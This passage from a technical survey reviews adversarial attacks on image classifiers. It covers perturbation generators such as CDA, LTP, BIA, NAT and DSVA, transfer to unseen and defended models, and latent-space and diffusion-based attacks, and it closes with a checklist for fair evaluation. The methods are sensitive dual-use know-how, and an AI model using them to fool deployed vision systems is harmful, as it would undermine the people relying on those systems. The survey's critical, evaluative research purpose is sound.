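|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

A generator can have a high fooling rate even if it has collapsed to producing nearly the same perturbation for every image. To check for this, the tester can give each image the perturbation that the generator made for a different image. If the fooling rate hardly falls, the generator has learned a universal perturbation. That may be acceptable for finding errors, but the tester then learns little about images that a tailored perturbation would have fooled.

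Targeted attacks usually need a separate generator for each class. Baluja and Fischer trained ten networks to cover the ten MNIST digits. Covering ImageNet this way would take 1,000 networks, and training one took them hours. An average over a few target classes can miss a failure such as the one on "volcano", so the tester should report each class separately.

Adversarial Transformation Networks and AdvGAN's hinge loss only discourage large changes, so some perturbations may far exceed the intended limit even when the average is small. Baluja and Fischer's experiment with all ten MNIST generators shows how this can distort a success rate. When they gave each of 1,000 images to the ten networks separately, all ten succeeded on 283 images. When they fed each network's output into the next, all ten succeeded on 741, because the original digit faded a little more at each step, and most digits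 were unrecognisable by the ninth network.

A tester should measure every perturbation in the final saved image, after clipping and rounding, because rounding can push a perturbation over even a hard limit. For example, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 is 7.9 brightness steps on a 0–255 scale, so a change at the limit rounds to 8 steps and slightly exceeds it.

Generators also overfit to the target. One of Baluja and Fischer's MNIST generators succeeded on 82.5% of images against the classifier it was trained on, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others. One of those four differed from the original classifier only in its random starting weights, and the success rate against it was 15.7%. Overfitting doesn't matter if the tester has the exact model that will be in use. Otherwise, a simple check is to retrain the target from new random weights and attack it again, which shows how much of the success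 rate depends on one particular set of weights.

### Using generators in adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a model more robust by training it on perturbed inputs with the correct labels. It needs new perturbations for every batch. PGD takes several gradient computations per image to produce them, and a generator could do so much faster.

Baluja and Fischer proposed training generators for a few random target classes, mixing their outputs into the training batches, and replacing any generator that stopped working. They did not test this. Hayes and Danezis ran a simpler version for 20 rounds on a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. In each round they trained a generator against the model, then retrained the model on the generator's perturbations. The retrained model classified nearly all of those perturbed images correctly, but a new generator could fool it again. The success of new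 generators fell by only 25% over the 20 rounds and had levelled off by the end.

*Machine vs Machine* (2017) treats the problem as a game between a classifier and an attack network, and looks for the classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate against such networks. This protects only against perturbations the attack network can learn to make, and a stronger attack may find others.

In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured how serious that problem can be. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 together with three kinds of generator, then attacked it using 20 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031.

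| Source of training perturbations | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy under PGD | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3% | 47.0% | 1,311 |
| Generator given the image | 94.5% | 0.01% | 294 |
| Generator given the image and its gradient | 85.8% | 51.2% | 618 |
| The same, applied twice | 85.4% | 54.3% | 805 |

The model trained with the image-only generator had learned to resist that generator's perturbations and almost no others. The other two generators also received the gradient of the classifier's loss for each image, which gave them current information about the model's weaknesses as the model changed. *Generative Adversarial Trainer* (2017) had already used gradients as input to a generator.

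Jiang and colleagues took the accuracy figures for PGD training from Mądry and colleagues instead of training that model themselves. On CIFAR-100, where they did train it, the ranking was the same. Accuracy was 23.8% with PGD training and 28.7% and 31.0% with the gradient-fed generators. The generators were also fairly strong attacks. The one given a single gradient reduced the accuracy of the model trained with it to 49.7%, compared with 51.2% for 20 steps of PGD and 47.7% for 100 steps.

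Apart from transferred perturbations, however, the evaluation's only test that didn't use the model's gradients was 100,000 random perturbations per image, which left accuracy at 82.7%. Random perturbations are a far weaker attack than PGD and could not have revealed gradient masking. Square Attack would have been a better check.

Collapse matters more in adversarial training than in testing, because the model quickly learns to resist one repeated pattern. *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021) trains a generator of chat replies against a model that tries to distinguish them from human ones. The generator settled on one kind of reply that worked in most conversations, which made training inefficient. To remedy this, the paper varies the randomness of the generator's word choices and adds a second model that detects replies unrelated to the conversation.

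*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) generates varied perturbations from random numbers, without showing the generator the image. The generator is trained to maximize a measure of distance between the distributions of perturbed and original images, without using class labels. The paper reports robustness comparable to the best published methods. Because the image-only generator did so badly in Jiang and colleagues' test, a model trained this way needs testing with strong attacks not used in its training.

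## Making a generator work on unseen models and data

Baluja and Fischer's MNIST generators did badly on models they had not trained against, and the same happens on ImageNet. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested a generator trained against VGG-19. With an ℓ∞ limit of 10 brightness steps, it fooled the closely related VGG-16 on 99.3% of images but PiT-B, a vision transformer, on only 9.5%.

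A generator can fail on unseen models partly because the usual training loss depends only on the surrogate's final scores. Many patterns can lower the score of the true class, and over a million or more training images, the generator learns whichever ones work best against one fixed set of weights. Some disrupt features that most classifiers use, such as common textures, and will probably transfer. Others exploit quirks of the surrogate and can lower the loss just as much. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing the loss, the training images, the surrogate and the generator.

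### A loss that compares two predictions

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a generator to maximise the change between two predictions. Later papers call their method CDA or CDTP. Let $a_k$ be the surrogate's raw score for class $k$ on the original image and $a'_k$ its score on the perturbed one. The generator maximises the "relativistic" cross-entropy:

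$$L_{\text{CDA}}=-\ln\frac{e^{a'_y-a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k-a_k}}$$

Here $y$ can be the class that the surrogate predicts for the original image, so the training images need no labels.

Suppose the raw scores for an image are 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship, which gives cat a probability of 0.95. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the cat score is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so the image has little influence on training at first. In the relativistic loss, all three differences start at zero and the fraction is 1/3, so the gradient is −0.67. With 1,000 classes it would be −0.999. Images that the surrogate classifies confidently therefore affect training from the start.

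Naseer and colleagues compared the two losses with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and paintings as training images. The relativistic loss raised the fooling rate from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16 and from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. They think the comparison with the original image helps the generator learn something that doesn't depend on the kind of picture, but larger gradients might explain the gain just as well.

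CDA also did better than GAP on the surrogate itself. With a limit of 10 steps, its fooling rate on VGG-16 was 99.8%, against 80.8% for GAP's per-image perturbations. Some of this gain may come from clipping, because CDA's generator produces a new image and clips each value separately, which lets many more values reach the limit than GAP's scaling does.

### Training on paintings, comics and X-rays

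An attacker may not know what kind of images the target model was trained on. Naseer and colleagues therefore trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics images or 10,000 chest X-rays, and tested them on ImageNet photographs.

When the surrogate was an ImageNet model, the choice of training pictures made little difference. Generators trained against ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 95.4% of photographs after training on ImageNet, 88.9% after comics and 87.0% after paintings. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the target, the generator trained on comics did better (58.2%) than the one trained on ImageNet (52.6%). With this pairing, all three generators did worse than the iterative universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which reached 63.4%, although Naseer and colleagues write that their own success rates are much higher than those of earlier universal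 methods.

The attack was much weaker when the surrogate had not been trained on ImageNet either. Naseer and colleagues used ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, as the surrogate and compared the attack with random Gaussian noise. The table gives fooling rates on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

| ℓ∞ limit, in brightness steps | Random noise | Trained on X-rays | Trained on comics |
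|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.1% | 22.0% | 33.7% |
| 16 | 25.8% | 34.5% | 51.8% |
| 32 | 47.2% | 62.2% | 71.9% |

At 10 steps, the X-ray generator was only four points better than noise. The figures of "∼88%" and "∼72%" in the paper's conclusion come from the limit of 32, where noise alone changes nearly half of ResNet-50's predictions.

### Pushing the middle layers apart

LTP, a method from 2021, ignores the surrogate's final scores. It trains the generator to change the features in a middle layer $l$, written $f_l(x)$. In the form that Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, give, the generator minimises

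$$L_{\text{LTP}}=-\lVert f_l(x)-f_l(x')\rVert_2^2$$

The idea is that middle layers respond to textures and simple shapes, features that different networks share, while the last layers are more specific to each model. LTP needs no labels, but the tester has to choose the layer, and Nakka and Alahi point out that choosing it requires at least one extra model to test on.

BIA, from 2022, trains its generator only on ImageNet but is designed to fool models trained on unknown kinds of data. It minimises the cosine similarity between the two sets of features, whereas LTP maximises the distance between them. Suppose a layer has two features, with values 3 and 4. Doubling both gives a squared distance of 25, which improves LTP's loss, but the cosine similarity stays at 1, so BIA's loss doesn't change. Changing the features to 4 and −3 instead reduces the cosine similarity to 0 and improves both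 losses.

In Nakka and Alahi's tests on nine models that identify birds, cars and aircraft, BIA and LTP both lowered accuracy far more than CDA did. The models were 90.8% accurate on unmodified images, 70.7% under CDA, 50.9% under BIA and 50.1% under LTP. So BIA had no advantage over LTP on the problem it was designed for, at least with these targets, which all have similar convolutional architectures.

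### Attacking one channel at a time

Nakka and Alahi looked at which features LTP's generator changes. Their surrogate was VGG-16, and the attacked layer has 512 channels, each the output of one filter across the whole image. In their example, one channel changed a great deal, a few changed moderately, and 424 hardly changed. The most disrupted channels all responded to circular textures, and the generator added much the same circular pattern to every image. LTP's loss encourages large changes in a few features because it squares each change, so a change of 10 in one feature counts for more (100) than a change of 1 in each of 50 features (50).

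Such a perturbation should transfer only to models that depend on the same texture. NAT therefore trains a separate generator for each channel $j$, using LTP's loss on that channel alone. Nakka and Alahi first trained all 512 generators on about 3% of ImageNet. At 15 minutes each, this took 128 hours. They then ranked the generators by how well each fooled a DenseNet-121 and fully trained the best 40.

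The table gives average fooling rates on 41 ImageNet models, with a limit of 10 steps. In the last column, an attack counts as successful if any of the first ten generators changes the prediction.

| Target models | CDA | BIA | LTP | NAT, first generator | NAT, any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional | 60.9% | 64.8% | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% |
| 7 transformers | 17.9% | 18.9% | 15.5% | 25.0% | 44.9% |
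| 18 hybrid or efficient | 34.2% | 32.7% | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% |

The results for channel 241 support Nakka and Alahi's explanation. That channel's generator produces a pattern much like LTP's and averaged 43.4% over the 41 models, close to LTP's 46.0%. Of the 40 generators, 33 beat LTP's average.

The DenseNet-121 used to rank the generators is also one of the 41 targets. This helped NAT somewhat, but not enough to explain its lead. Nakka and Alahi also ranked the generators using only VGG-16, and the one for channel 329 came first. It averaged 56.4%, compared with 60.6% for the generator ranked first using DenseNet-121. The last column is harder to compare with the others because the tester needs up to ten queries per image to find which perturbation works, while LTP had only one attempt.

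### The choice of surrogate

Wu and colleagues trained CDA and BIA against four surrogates. The next table shows both methods' average fooling rates over 12 target models, six of them convolutional networks, with a limit of 10 steps.

| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 45.4% | 50.5% | 64.3% | 75.6% |
| BIA | 52.0% | 53.2% | 54.8% | 26.1% |

Replacing VGG-19 with the vision transformer ViT-B/16 raised CDA's rate by 30 points, far more than the relativistic loss did, but halved BIA's rate. Middle-layer features would therefore seem to transfer better than final scores in a test that used only VGG-19, but worse in one that used only ViT-B/16.

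Wu and colleagues' method, DSVA, uses two vision transformers that learned without labels. DINO learned by matching different views of the same image, and its features mostly reflect shape. MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and its features mostly reflect texture. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, computes a "query" and a "key" for each one, and compares queries with keys to determine how much information each patch should take from the others. DSVA trains the generator to perturb an image so that its DINO keys and MAE queries differ as much as possible from the original's. It gives more weight to the patches that DINO and MAE attend to most.

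DSVA averaged 79.5% on the same 12 targets. It averaged 65.1% with DINO alone and 66.4% with MAE alone, both less than CDA trained against an ordinary ViT-B/16. DSVA's four-point lead over CDA therefore depends on having two surrogates. Wu and colleagues did not train CDA against two surrogates, which would have been the fairer comparison. Training DSVA took up to seven hours on one graphics card, compared with four for the single-model versions.

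Transfer to other kinds of data varied a lot. DSVA fooled the nine bird, car and aircraft models on an average of about 70% of images, and BIA trained against DenseNet-169 fooled them on 68%. But no method fooled a house-number model on more than 13% of images, and the results on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were about as low. On CIFAR-10, BIA with VGG-19 reached 39%, higher than every version of DSVA, probably because the target model resembled VGG.

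### Keeping the object's outline inside the generator

*Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attack's loss unchanged and adds a second loss on the generator's internal features. Most generators in this section share a design with six residual blocks in the middle. Jeong and colleagues found that the first two blocks preserve the object's outline and the later ones blur it. They suspect that the later blocks therefore waste part of the perturbation on the background.

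Their method, SCGA, keeps a second copy of the generator, the "teacher". After each training step, each teacher weight θ′ moves slightly towards the trained generator's weight θ:

$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta' + 0.001\,\theta$$

This averages out short-lived changes. The extra loss applies when the trained generator's features in the first two blocks differ too much from the teacher's. An attack uses only the finished teacher, so it takes no longer than before.

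Jeong and colleagues added SCGA to six existing generators. GAMA, FACL and PDCL are successors to BIA that use a similar loss with additions. The table shows the gain in success rate, averaged over 21 models, and how much the overlap between the generator's features and the object varied from block to block. Jeong and colleagues use this variation as a measure of lost meaning.

| Generator | Gain in success rate, points | Variation before | Variation with SCGA |
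|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 8.6 | 2.77 | 1.51 |
| LTP | 8.5 | 2.59 | 2.98 |
| BIA | 1.5 | 2.82 | 2.06 |
| GAMA | 1.4 | 2.46 | 1.41 |
| FACL | 1.4 | 2.19 | 1.17 |
| PDCL | 0.1 | 2.08 | 0.71 |

The gains are real, but the explanation doesn't fit them well. LTP gained 8.5 points although its variation went up, and PDCL had the largest fall in variation but gained almost nothing. Jeong and colleagues also write that each component of SCGA helps, but in their test with BIA, adding the teacher without the consistency loss lowered the success rate on unseen ImageNet models from 42.6% to 33.4%. The rate rose only when both were added, to 44.0%.

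SCGA helped more on the bird, car and aircraft models, lowering their accuracy by a further 15 points when added to CDA, 9 when added to LTP and 4 when added to BIA. It takes little effort to try with an older generator, but there is little reason to add it to PDCL.

### Steering towards a chosen class

Targeted perturbations transfer much less well, because the unseen model has to make one particular error. TTP, a generator method from 2021, tries to make a perturbed image look to the surrogate like a real image of the target class. Let $p(x')$ be the surrogate's output for the perturbed image, as a probability distribution, and $p(x_t)$ its output for a real image from the target class. The core of the loss is

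$$L_{\text{TTP}}=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x')\,\Vert\,p(x_t)\big)+D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_t)\,\Vert\,p(x')\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are the same and is larger the more they differ. One term is large when the perturbed image has substantial probability on classes where the real image has almost none, and the other is large in the reverse case. TTP adds the same loss for randomly altered copies of the perturbed image, and a term that matches how similar the images in a batch are to each other.

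A loss based only on the label would train the generator to make the classifier assign a probability of 1 to "ship" and 0 to everything else. For a real picture of a ship, the classifier also assigns some probability to similar classes, and TTP trains the generator to reproduce those probabilities too. The aim is for features typical of real ships to mislead other models as well.

Results for iterative attacks show how hard it is to make an unseen model choose a particular class. Wang and colleagues tested nine such attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a limit of 16/255 and 300 steps per image. The best, L2T, reached the chosen class on 80.5% of images for VGG-16 and 41.5% for a vision transformer, but only 0.2% for a model trained to resist attack. On that model, OPS reached 45.2%, while the other seven attacks did no better than L2T.

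### Two comparisons with very different averages

Wang and colleagues also compared seven untargeted generator methods on eight ordinary models and five defences, again with a limit of 16/255. The table shows results for some of these models and defences and the average over all 13, with three iterative attacks for comparison. DiffPure is a defence that cleans each image with a diffusion model before classifying it.

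| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | DiffPure | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 99.8% | 53.5% | 94.1% | 41.1% | 26.0% | 75.1% |
| CDTP (CDA) | 99.2% | 38.3% | 68.7% | 42.1% | 32.5% | 69.6% |
| DSVA | 90.3% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 42.5% | 46.9% | 58.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 90.1% | 18.1% | 27.0% | 41.2% | 45.3% | 52.2% |
| DiffAttack | 51.3% | 30.7% | 47.1% | 45.7% | 34.3% | 48.2% |
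| ADA | 89.4% | 18.1% | 39.5% | 38.4% | 26.3% | 44.1% |
| FAP | 68.4% | 16.0% | 32.6% | 41.8% | 21.4% | 42.9% |
| MI-FGSM (iterative) | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| MEF (iterative) | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 44.3% | 77.5% |
| OPS (iterative) | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% | 88.9% | 91.2% |

MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to iterative FGSM, is a common baseline in older papers. Both LTP and CDTP beat it easily. MEF looks for perturbations that keep working when their values change slightly, and it slightly outperformed LTP. OPS averages over random changes to both the image and the surrogate, and beat every generator by at least 16 points. Generators are still much faster once trained, but they are no longer the strongest transfer attacks.

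It is uncertain which surrogate models the generators trained against. Wang and colleagues use ResNet-50 unless they specify another model, and they specify none for the generators. But GE-AdvGAN fooled ResNet-50 on only 68.1% of images, a lower rate than for any of the other three convolutional networks, which would be strange if it had trained against ResNet-50. DSVA normally trains against DINO and MAE. The comparison therefore probably mixes surrogates, and Wu and colleagues' results show that this alone can reverse a ranking. The averages also include ResNet-50, and leaving it out lowers LTP's average to 73.0% and CDTP's to 67.4%.

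Nakka and Alahi report much lower averages for their 41 models, at 44.6% for LTP, 42.0% for BIA and 40.7% for CDA. (Averaging their results model by model gives slightly higher figures, 46.0%, 42.9% and 41.9%.) Several differences push the two sets of results apart:

- Nakka and Alahi used a limit of 10 steps instead of 16. In the ChexNet tests, that difference was worth up to 18 points on ResNet-50.
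- In their test, 25 of the 41 models are transformers, hybrids or other recent designs, on which all three methods do badly.
- They used VGG-16 as the surrogate, which seems to be a poor choice for attacking transformers.
- They report fooling rates, while Wang and colleagues count all wrong answers.

The two tests' results differ widely even on models with the same name. LTP fooled Swin, a vision transformer, on 17.9% of images in one test and 94.1% in Wang and colleagues' test. The larger limit in that test is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the surrogate or the exact version of Swin probably matters too. DSVA, by contrast, did worse in Wang and colleagues' test than in its own paper on all six models with matching names, despite the larger limit, which suggests that they ran a weaker version of it.

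### Models trained to resist attack

On Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained model, LTP scored 41.1% and CDTP 42.1%. Plain iterative FGSM, the weakest transfer attack in their comparison, scored 39.7%, so the generators seem to have added very little to the model's ordinary errors.

Older papers report far higher rates. Naseer and colleagues attacked three Inception-type models that had trained on perturbations made with other networks. With a limit of 16 steps, their paintings generator succeeded on 65% to 75% of images, and on 76% to 85% after they blurred its output slightly before clipping. (For comics with blurring, the three figures are identical to those of a different attack in the same table, probably through a copying error.)

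Longer training made the generator better against ordinary models but worse against these defended models. Naseer and colleagues think the generator gradually learns the kind of pattern that defended models have already seen in training, so they stopped training early when attacking defended models. A tester has to try the generator on a defended model to choose the stopping point, so the final test needs different defended models.

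Models with newer defences are much harder to fool. With a limit of 10 steps, DSVA fooled six older defended models on 53% to 89% of images. Wu and colleagues then tried eight models with stronger defences and raised the limit to 16, because at 10 the rates were too low to compare. The average fooling rates were 18% for DSVA, 19% for the version with DINO alone, and 12% for the best CDA generator. A high transfer rate against "adversarially trained" models is therefore hard to interpret unless the models are named.

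The choice of success measure matters most on such models. Jeong and colleagues used BIA to attack an adversarially trained vision transformer that was only 48.8% accurate before the attack. BIA made the model misclassify 11.7% of the images it had classified correctly, and changed its prediction on 25.5% of all images. After the attack, the model was wrong on 54.4% of images. A paper could report any of these three numbers as BIA's result. However, the model's accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, because the perturbations also corrected 5.0% of its original errors. Jeong and colleagues call this share the accidental correction rate.

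### A checklist for a fair transfer test

- Train every method against the same surrogate, then repeat the comparison with at least one surrogate of a different architecture. Leave the surrogates out of the average.
- Use the same perturbation limit for all methods.
- Set aside some models for choosing the layer, the channel, the amount of blurring and the stopping point. Don't use them again as targets.
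- Report convolutional networks, transformers and defended models separately, with the exact version of each. An overall average depends mostly on how many of each kind the tester picked.
- Give the accuracy on unmodified images and the success rate on images the model first classified correctly. If you report a fooling rate, add the accidental correction rate.
- Run random noise at the same limit, so that readers can see how many errors any change of that size would cause.
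- Give every method the same number of attempts per image. If one method may try ten perturbations, let the others try ten as well, for example from generators trained against different surrogates.
- Include a strong recent iterative attack such as OPS or MEF. A win over FGSM or MI-FGSM shows very little.
- To test transfer to unknown data, use several unrelated kinds of images and check that neither the surrogate nor the generator trained on any of them.

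## Searching inside a generative model for misleading inputs

The generators in the last two sections learned to produce perturbations. A tester can also take a generator that learned only to produce ordinary images, keep its weights fixed, and search over its input. The input is a latent code, a list of perhaps 64 or 128 numbers from which the generator produces an image. A small change to the code might thicken one stroke of a handwritten digit. This can turn many pixels from black to white, which far exceeds a small ℓ∞ limit, and still leave a plausible digit.

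### Random search in widening shells

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) trained a GAN to generate MNIST digits from codes of 64 numbers. To start from a real image, they need a code that reproduces it, so they also trained an inverter, a network that turns an image into a code. They trained the inverter to reduce both the difference between an image and the one generated from its code, and the difference between a random code and the code recovered from its generated image.

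Write $G$ for the generator, $I$ for the inverter and $c$ for the class that the target predicts. For an image $x$, the attack looks for the nearest code whose picture gets a different prediction:

$$z^*=\arg\min_{z}\lVert z-I(x)\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(G(z))\neq c(x)$$

The search works outwards from the starting code:

1. Draw 5,000 random codes at distances of 0 to 0.01 from $I(x)$.
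2. Turn each code into a picture and query the target.
3. If any prediction differs from the original one, return the picture with the nearest code. Otherwise repeat with distances of 0.01 to 0.02, then 0.02 to 0.03, and so on.

This search needs only labels, so it also works on a random forest, a set of decision trees that has no gradient. But it uses many queries. Against LeNet, the nearest misleading code was 1.61 away on average, and reaching that distance takes about 160 shells, or 800,000 queries for one digit. Zhao and colleagues found that a second version, which starts with a wide range and narrows it each time it finds an error, was about four times faster.

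The search continues until the prediction changes, so its success rate is always 100%, as with the Boundary Attack. Even a perfect classifier would "fail" eventually, when the generator produces a different digit. The distance is more informative, averaging 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet with 98.7% accuracy.

A changed prediction is not necessarily an error. In the photographs of churches and towers, the search changed the prediction from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings or turning a tree into a tower. When the search has added a tower, "tower" may well be the correct answer.

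Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes keep the class the same. In a pilot study with 20 digits, people said that 88% of the images made to fool the random forest looked handwritten, and 71% of those made to fool LeNet. But this doesn't show that the images kept their class, because a 5 changed into a neat 3 would also look handwritten.

### Asking the generator for a class

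*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that the model labels differently than people do. The image doesn't have to be a modified version of an original, so there is no limit on its distance from one. Taken literally, the definition also covers ordinary mistakes on unmodified photographs.

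Their GAN takes a class as well as a code, so the tester can ask for a 3. The attack picks a random starting code $z^0$ and follows gradients through the target and the generator to minimise

$$-\ln p_t(G(z,s))+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\varepsilon,\,0\big)-\lambda_2\ln q_s(G(z,s))$$

Here $s$ is the class requested from the generator, say 3, and $t$ is the wrong class that the target should predict, say 8. The first term falls as the target's probability for 8 rises. The second is zero while each of the $m$ numbers in the code stays within ε of its starting value. Song and colleagues added it mainly to vary the pictures, since the search might otherwise end at the same one every time. The third term uses $q_s$, the probability that the GAN's own classifier gives to 3, to keep the picture a 3. On MNIST, Song and colleagues set this term's weight to zero, so they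 relied on the generator to keep drawing the requested digit.

When an attempt fails, the attack starts again from a new random code, so every image it returns fools the target. To determine what each image shows, Song and colleagues had five crowd workers label it and took the majority vote. Workers could choose "N/A" if a picture was illegible. On real MNIST digits, this procedure gave the right label 99.6% of the time.

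They attacked two MNIST models with certified defences, which come with proofs about small pixel changes, and made 1,000 images per digit for each model. People gave the requested label to 86.6% of the images for one model and 88.8% for the other. For the digit 1, the shares were only 48.3% and 57.3%, so around half of the apparent errors on that digit were not valid.

Song and colleagues call these figures success rates and print them beside the certified limits. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, the proofs guarantee that pixel changes can cause errors on at most 35.0% and 5.8% of images. These certified limits are shares of ordinary images, whereas the 88.8% is a share of images that already fool the model. A model with very few weaknesses could produce a similar figure if the search restarted often enough. To measure how often the attack works, a tester must also count the starting codes from which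 the search found no misleading image.

The results still show that models that resist pixel changes can make errors on valid images. On the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ changes, the best published pixel attack succeeded 10.4% of the time. Song and colleagues made 100 images for each pairing of a requested digit with a wrong digit, and people confirmed the requested digit in 85.2% of them.

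Most of the confirmed images fooled only the model they were made for. A network with the same architecture but ordinary training classified 95.1% of them correctly. When the attack could also add pixel noise of up to 0.3, that accuracy fell to 78.3%.

### From GANs to diffusion models

Both of these studies trained their own GANs on small images with few classes. Researchers can avoid training a generator by using Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. It has an autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a code and expands the code back into a picture, and a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a code by removing the noise in steps.

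Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced DiffAttack, which uses both parts. It compresses a photograph and runs the last 5 of 20 denoising steps backwards. This gives a slightly noisy code that leads back to nearly the same photograph. The attack then adjusts the code over 30 rounds, using gradients from a surrogate classifier, with three aims:

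- It raises the surrogate's loss on the finished picture.
- It spreads out the diffusion model's attention, which normally links the name of the object to the pixels that show it. The hope is that a change that disrupts this link will also mislead unseen classifiers.
- It keeps the similarities between different parts of the picture close to those in the original, which preserves the layout.

Going further back gives the attack more freedom but distorts the image more. Chen and colleagues measured the distortion with FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. FID was 57.8 for the unmodified photographs, 66.7 when the attack went back 5 steps and 97.9 when it went back 10.

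With a ResNet-50 as surrogate, DiffAttack lowered a vision transformer's accuracy from 93.7% to 48.8%, while the best of seven other attacks lowered it to 63.9%. The difference was much smaller when averaged over ten unseen models, with accuracy at 39.2% under DiffAttack and 40.9% under the best other attack. Adding the attention term helped little, lowering average accuracy from 66.5% to 65.4% in a test with Inception v3 as surrogate. Chen and colleagues note that the attack takes a lot of computation, doesn't always fool even the surrogate, and transfers poorly when it targets a chosen class.

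*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes two attacks that use the diffusion process in other ways. AdvDiff adds gradients towards the target class while the model generates an image, and Diff-PGD cleans the image with a diffusion model during the gradient search.

### The Latent Transfer Attack

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) searches only the autoencoder's codes, without the diffusion steps. The attack, LTA, takes 150 gradient steps on the code. At each step it expands the code into a picture, resizes and crops the picture in four random ways, and averages the surrogate's loss over the four versions. Every ten steps it smooths the accumulated change to the code.

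The table compares LTA with four other attacks that used the same ResNet-50 surrogate and 1,000 ImageNet images. The typical pixel change is the root-mean-square change, in brightness steps, calculated from the average image quality that Shaar and colleagues report. The last column comes from a small study in which eight people judged whether single images were original or modified.

| Attack | ViT-B/16 | Average of four transformers | Typical pixel change | Judged original |
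|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 15.7% | 29.6% | 13.0 | 19.2% |
| P2FA | 39.4% | 68.1% | 11.5 | 11.5% |
| BFA | 49.5% | 72.8% | 11.5 | – |
| DiffAttack | 29.4% | 41.9% | 17.4 | 57.0% |
| LTA | 71.3% | 86.5% | 19.7 | 19.0% |

LTA scored 71.3% on ViT-B/16, almost 22 points above the next best result. It had no such lead on convolutional networks, and P2FA beat it on VGG-16 by 98.2% to 92.8%. DiffAttack scored 29.4% here, much lower than in its own paper but close to the 30.7% in the 2026 transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

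LTA's lead comes partly from larger changes. Shaar and colleagues give it a nominal ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, but the attack only penalises changes beyond the limit. If the change to every value in a picture exceeded the limit by 10 brightness steps, the penalty would be 0.39. Halving the surrogate's probability for the true class gains 0.69, so exceeding the limit is often worthwhile. The typical change is 19.7 steps, which confirms that many changes exceed 16. The nominal limit had almost no effect on the average success rate, which stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% for limits from 4/255 to 32/255.

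Compressing and expanding a photograph with the autoencoder is enough to change it by about 13 steps, so a tester should run the unmodified images through the autoencoder as a control. In Shaar and colleagues' tests, this control had a "success rate" of 10.2%.

Their best results came with VGG-16 as the surrogate, when LTA misled ViT-B/16 on 93.7% of images. The typical change in that test was 29 steps. To measure how much the latent code itself helps, a tester would need to give the pixel attacks an equally large budget.

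Some evidence suggests that the kind of change matters too. LTA's perturbations are mostly broad, smooth patterns, which are hard for a cleaning step to separate from the picture. Against the cleaning defence DiffPure, LTA still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 35.5% for DiffAttack and at most 29.4% for the pixel attacks. But larger changes also survive cleaning better, so this test has the same weakness. LTA took 38 seconds per image and DiffAttack took 68, compared with half a second for GI-FGSM.

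### Has the true label changed?

A tester who keeps pixel changes within a small norm limit can reuse the original label without checking it. This isn't safe in a search over latent codes, as the churches and towers show. Zhao and colleagues correctly reply that a large ε causes the same problem for pixel attacks, but a tester can make ε small enough to be safe. Nobody has established a safe distance for latent codes in general.

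Human labelling is the most direct check, and *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) includes it in its definition of a misleading input. The model must classify the original image correctly but give the altered image a different label, while most people must still give the altered image the original's label. The altered image must also look about as genuine as real ones. Requiring the model to classify the original correctly excludes ordinary mistakes, which Song and colleagues' definition allows.

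Labelling a random sample of the images is usually enough. If people confirm that 174 of 200 randomly chosen images are valid, the share of valid images overall is about 87%, give or take 5 percentage points. The tester should mix in unmodified images to measure the labellers' own error rate. The tester should also report how often labellers disagree, because a majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement. In Song and colleagues' study, all five workers agreed on only about half of the images.

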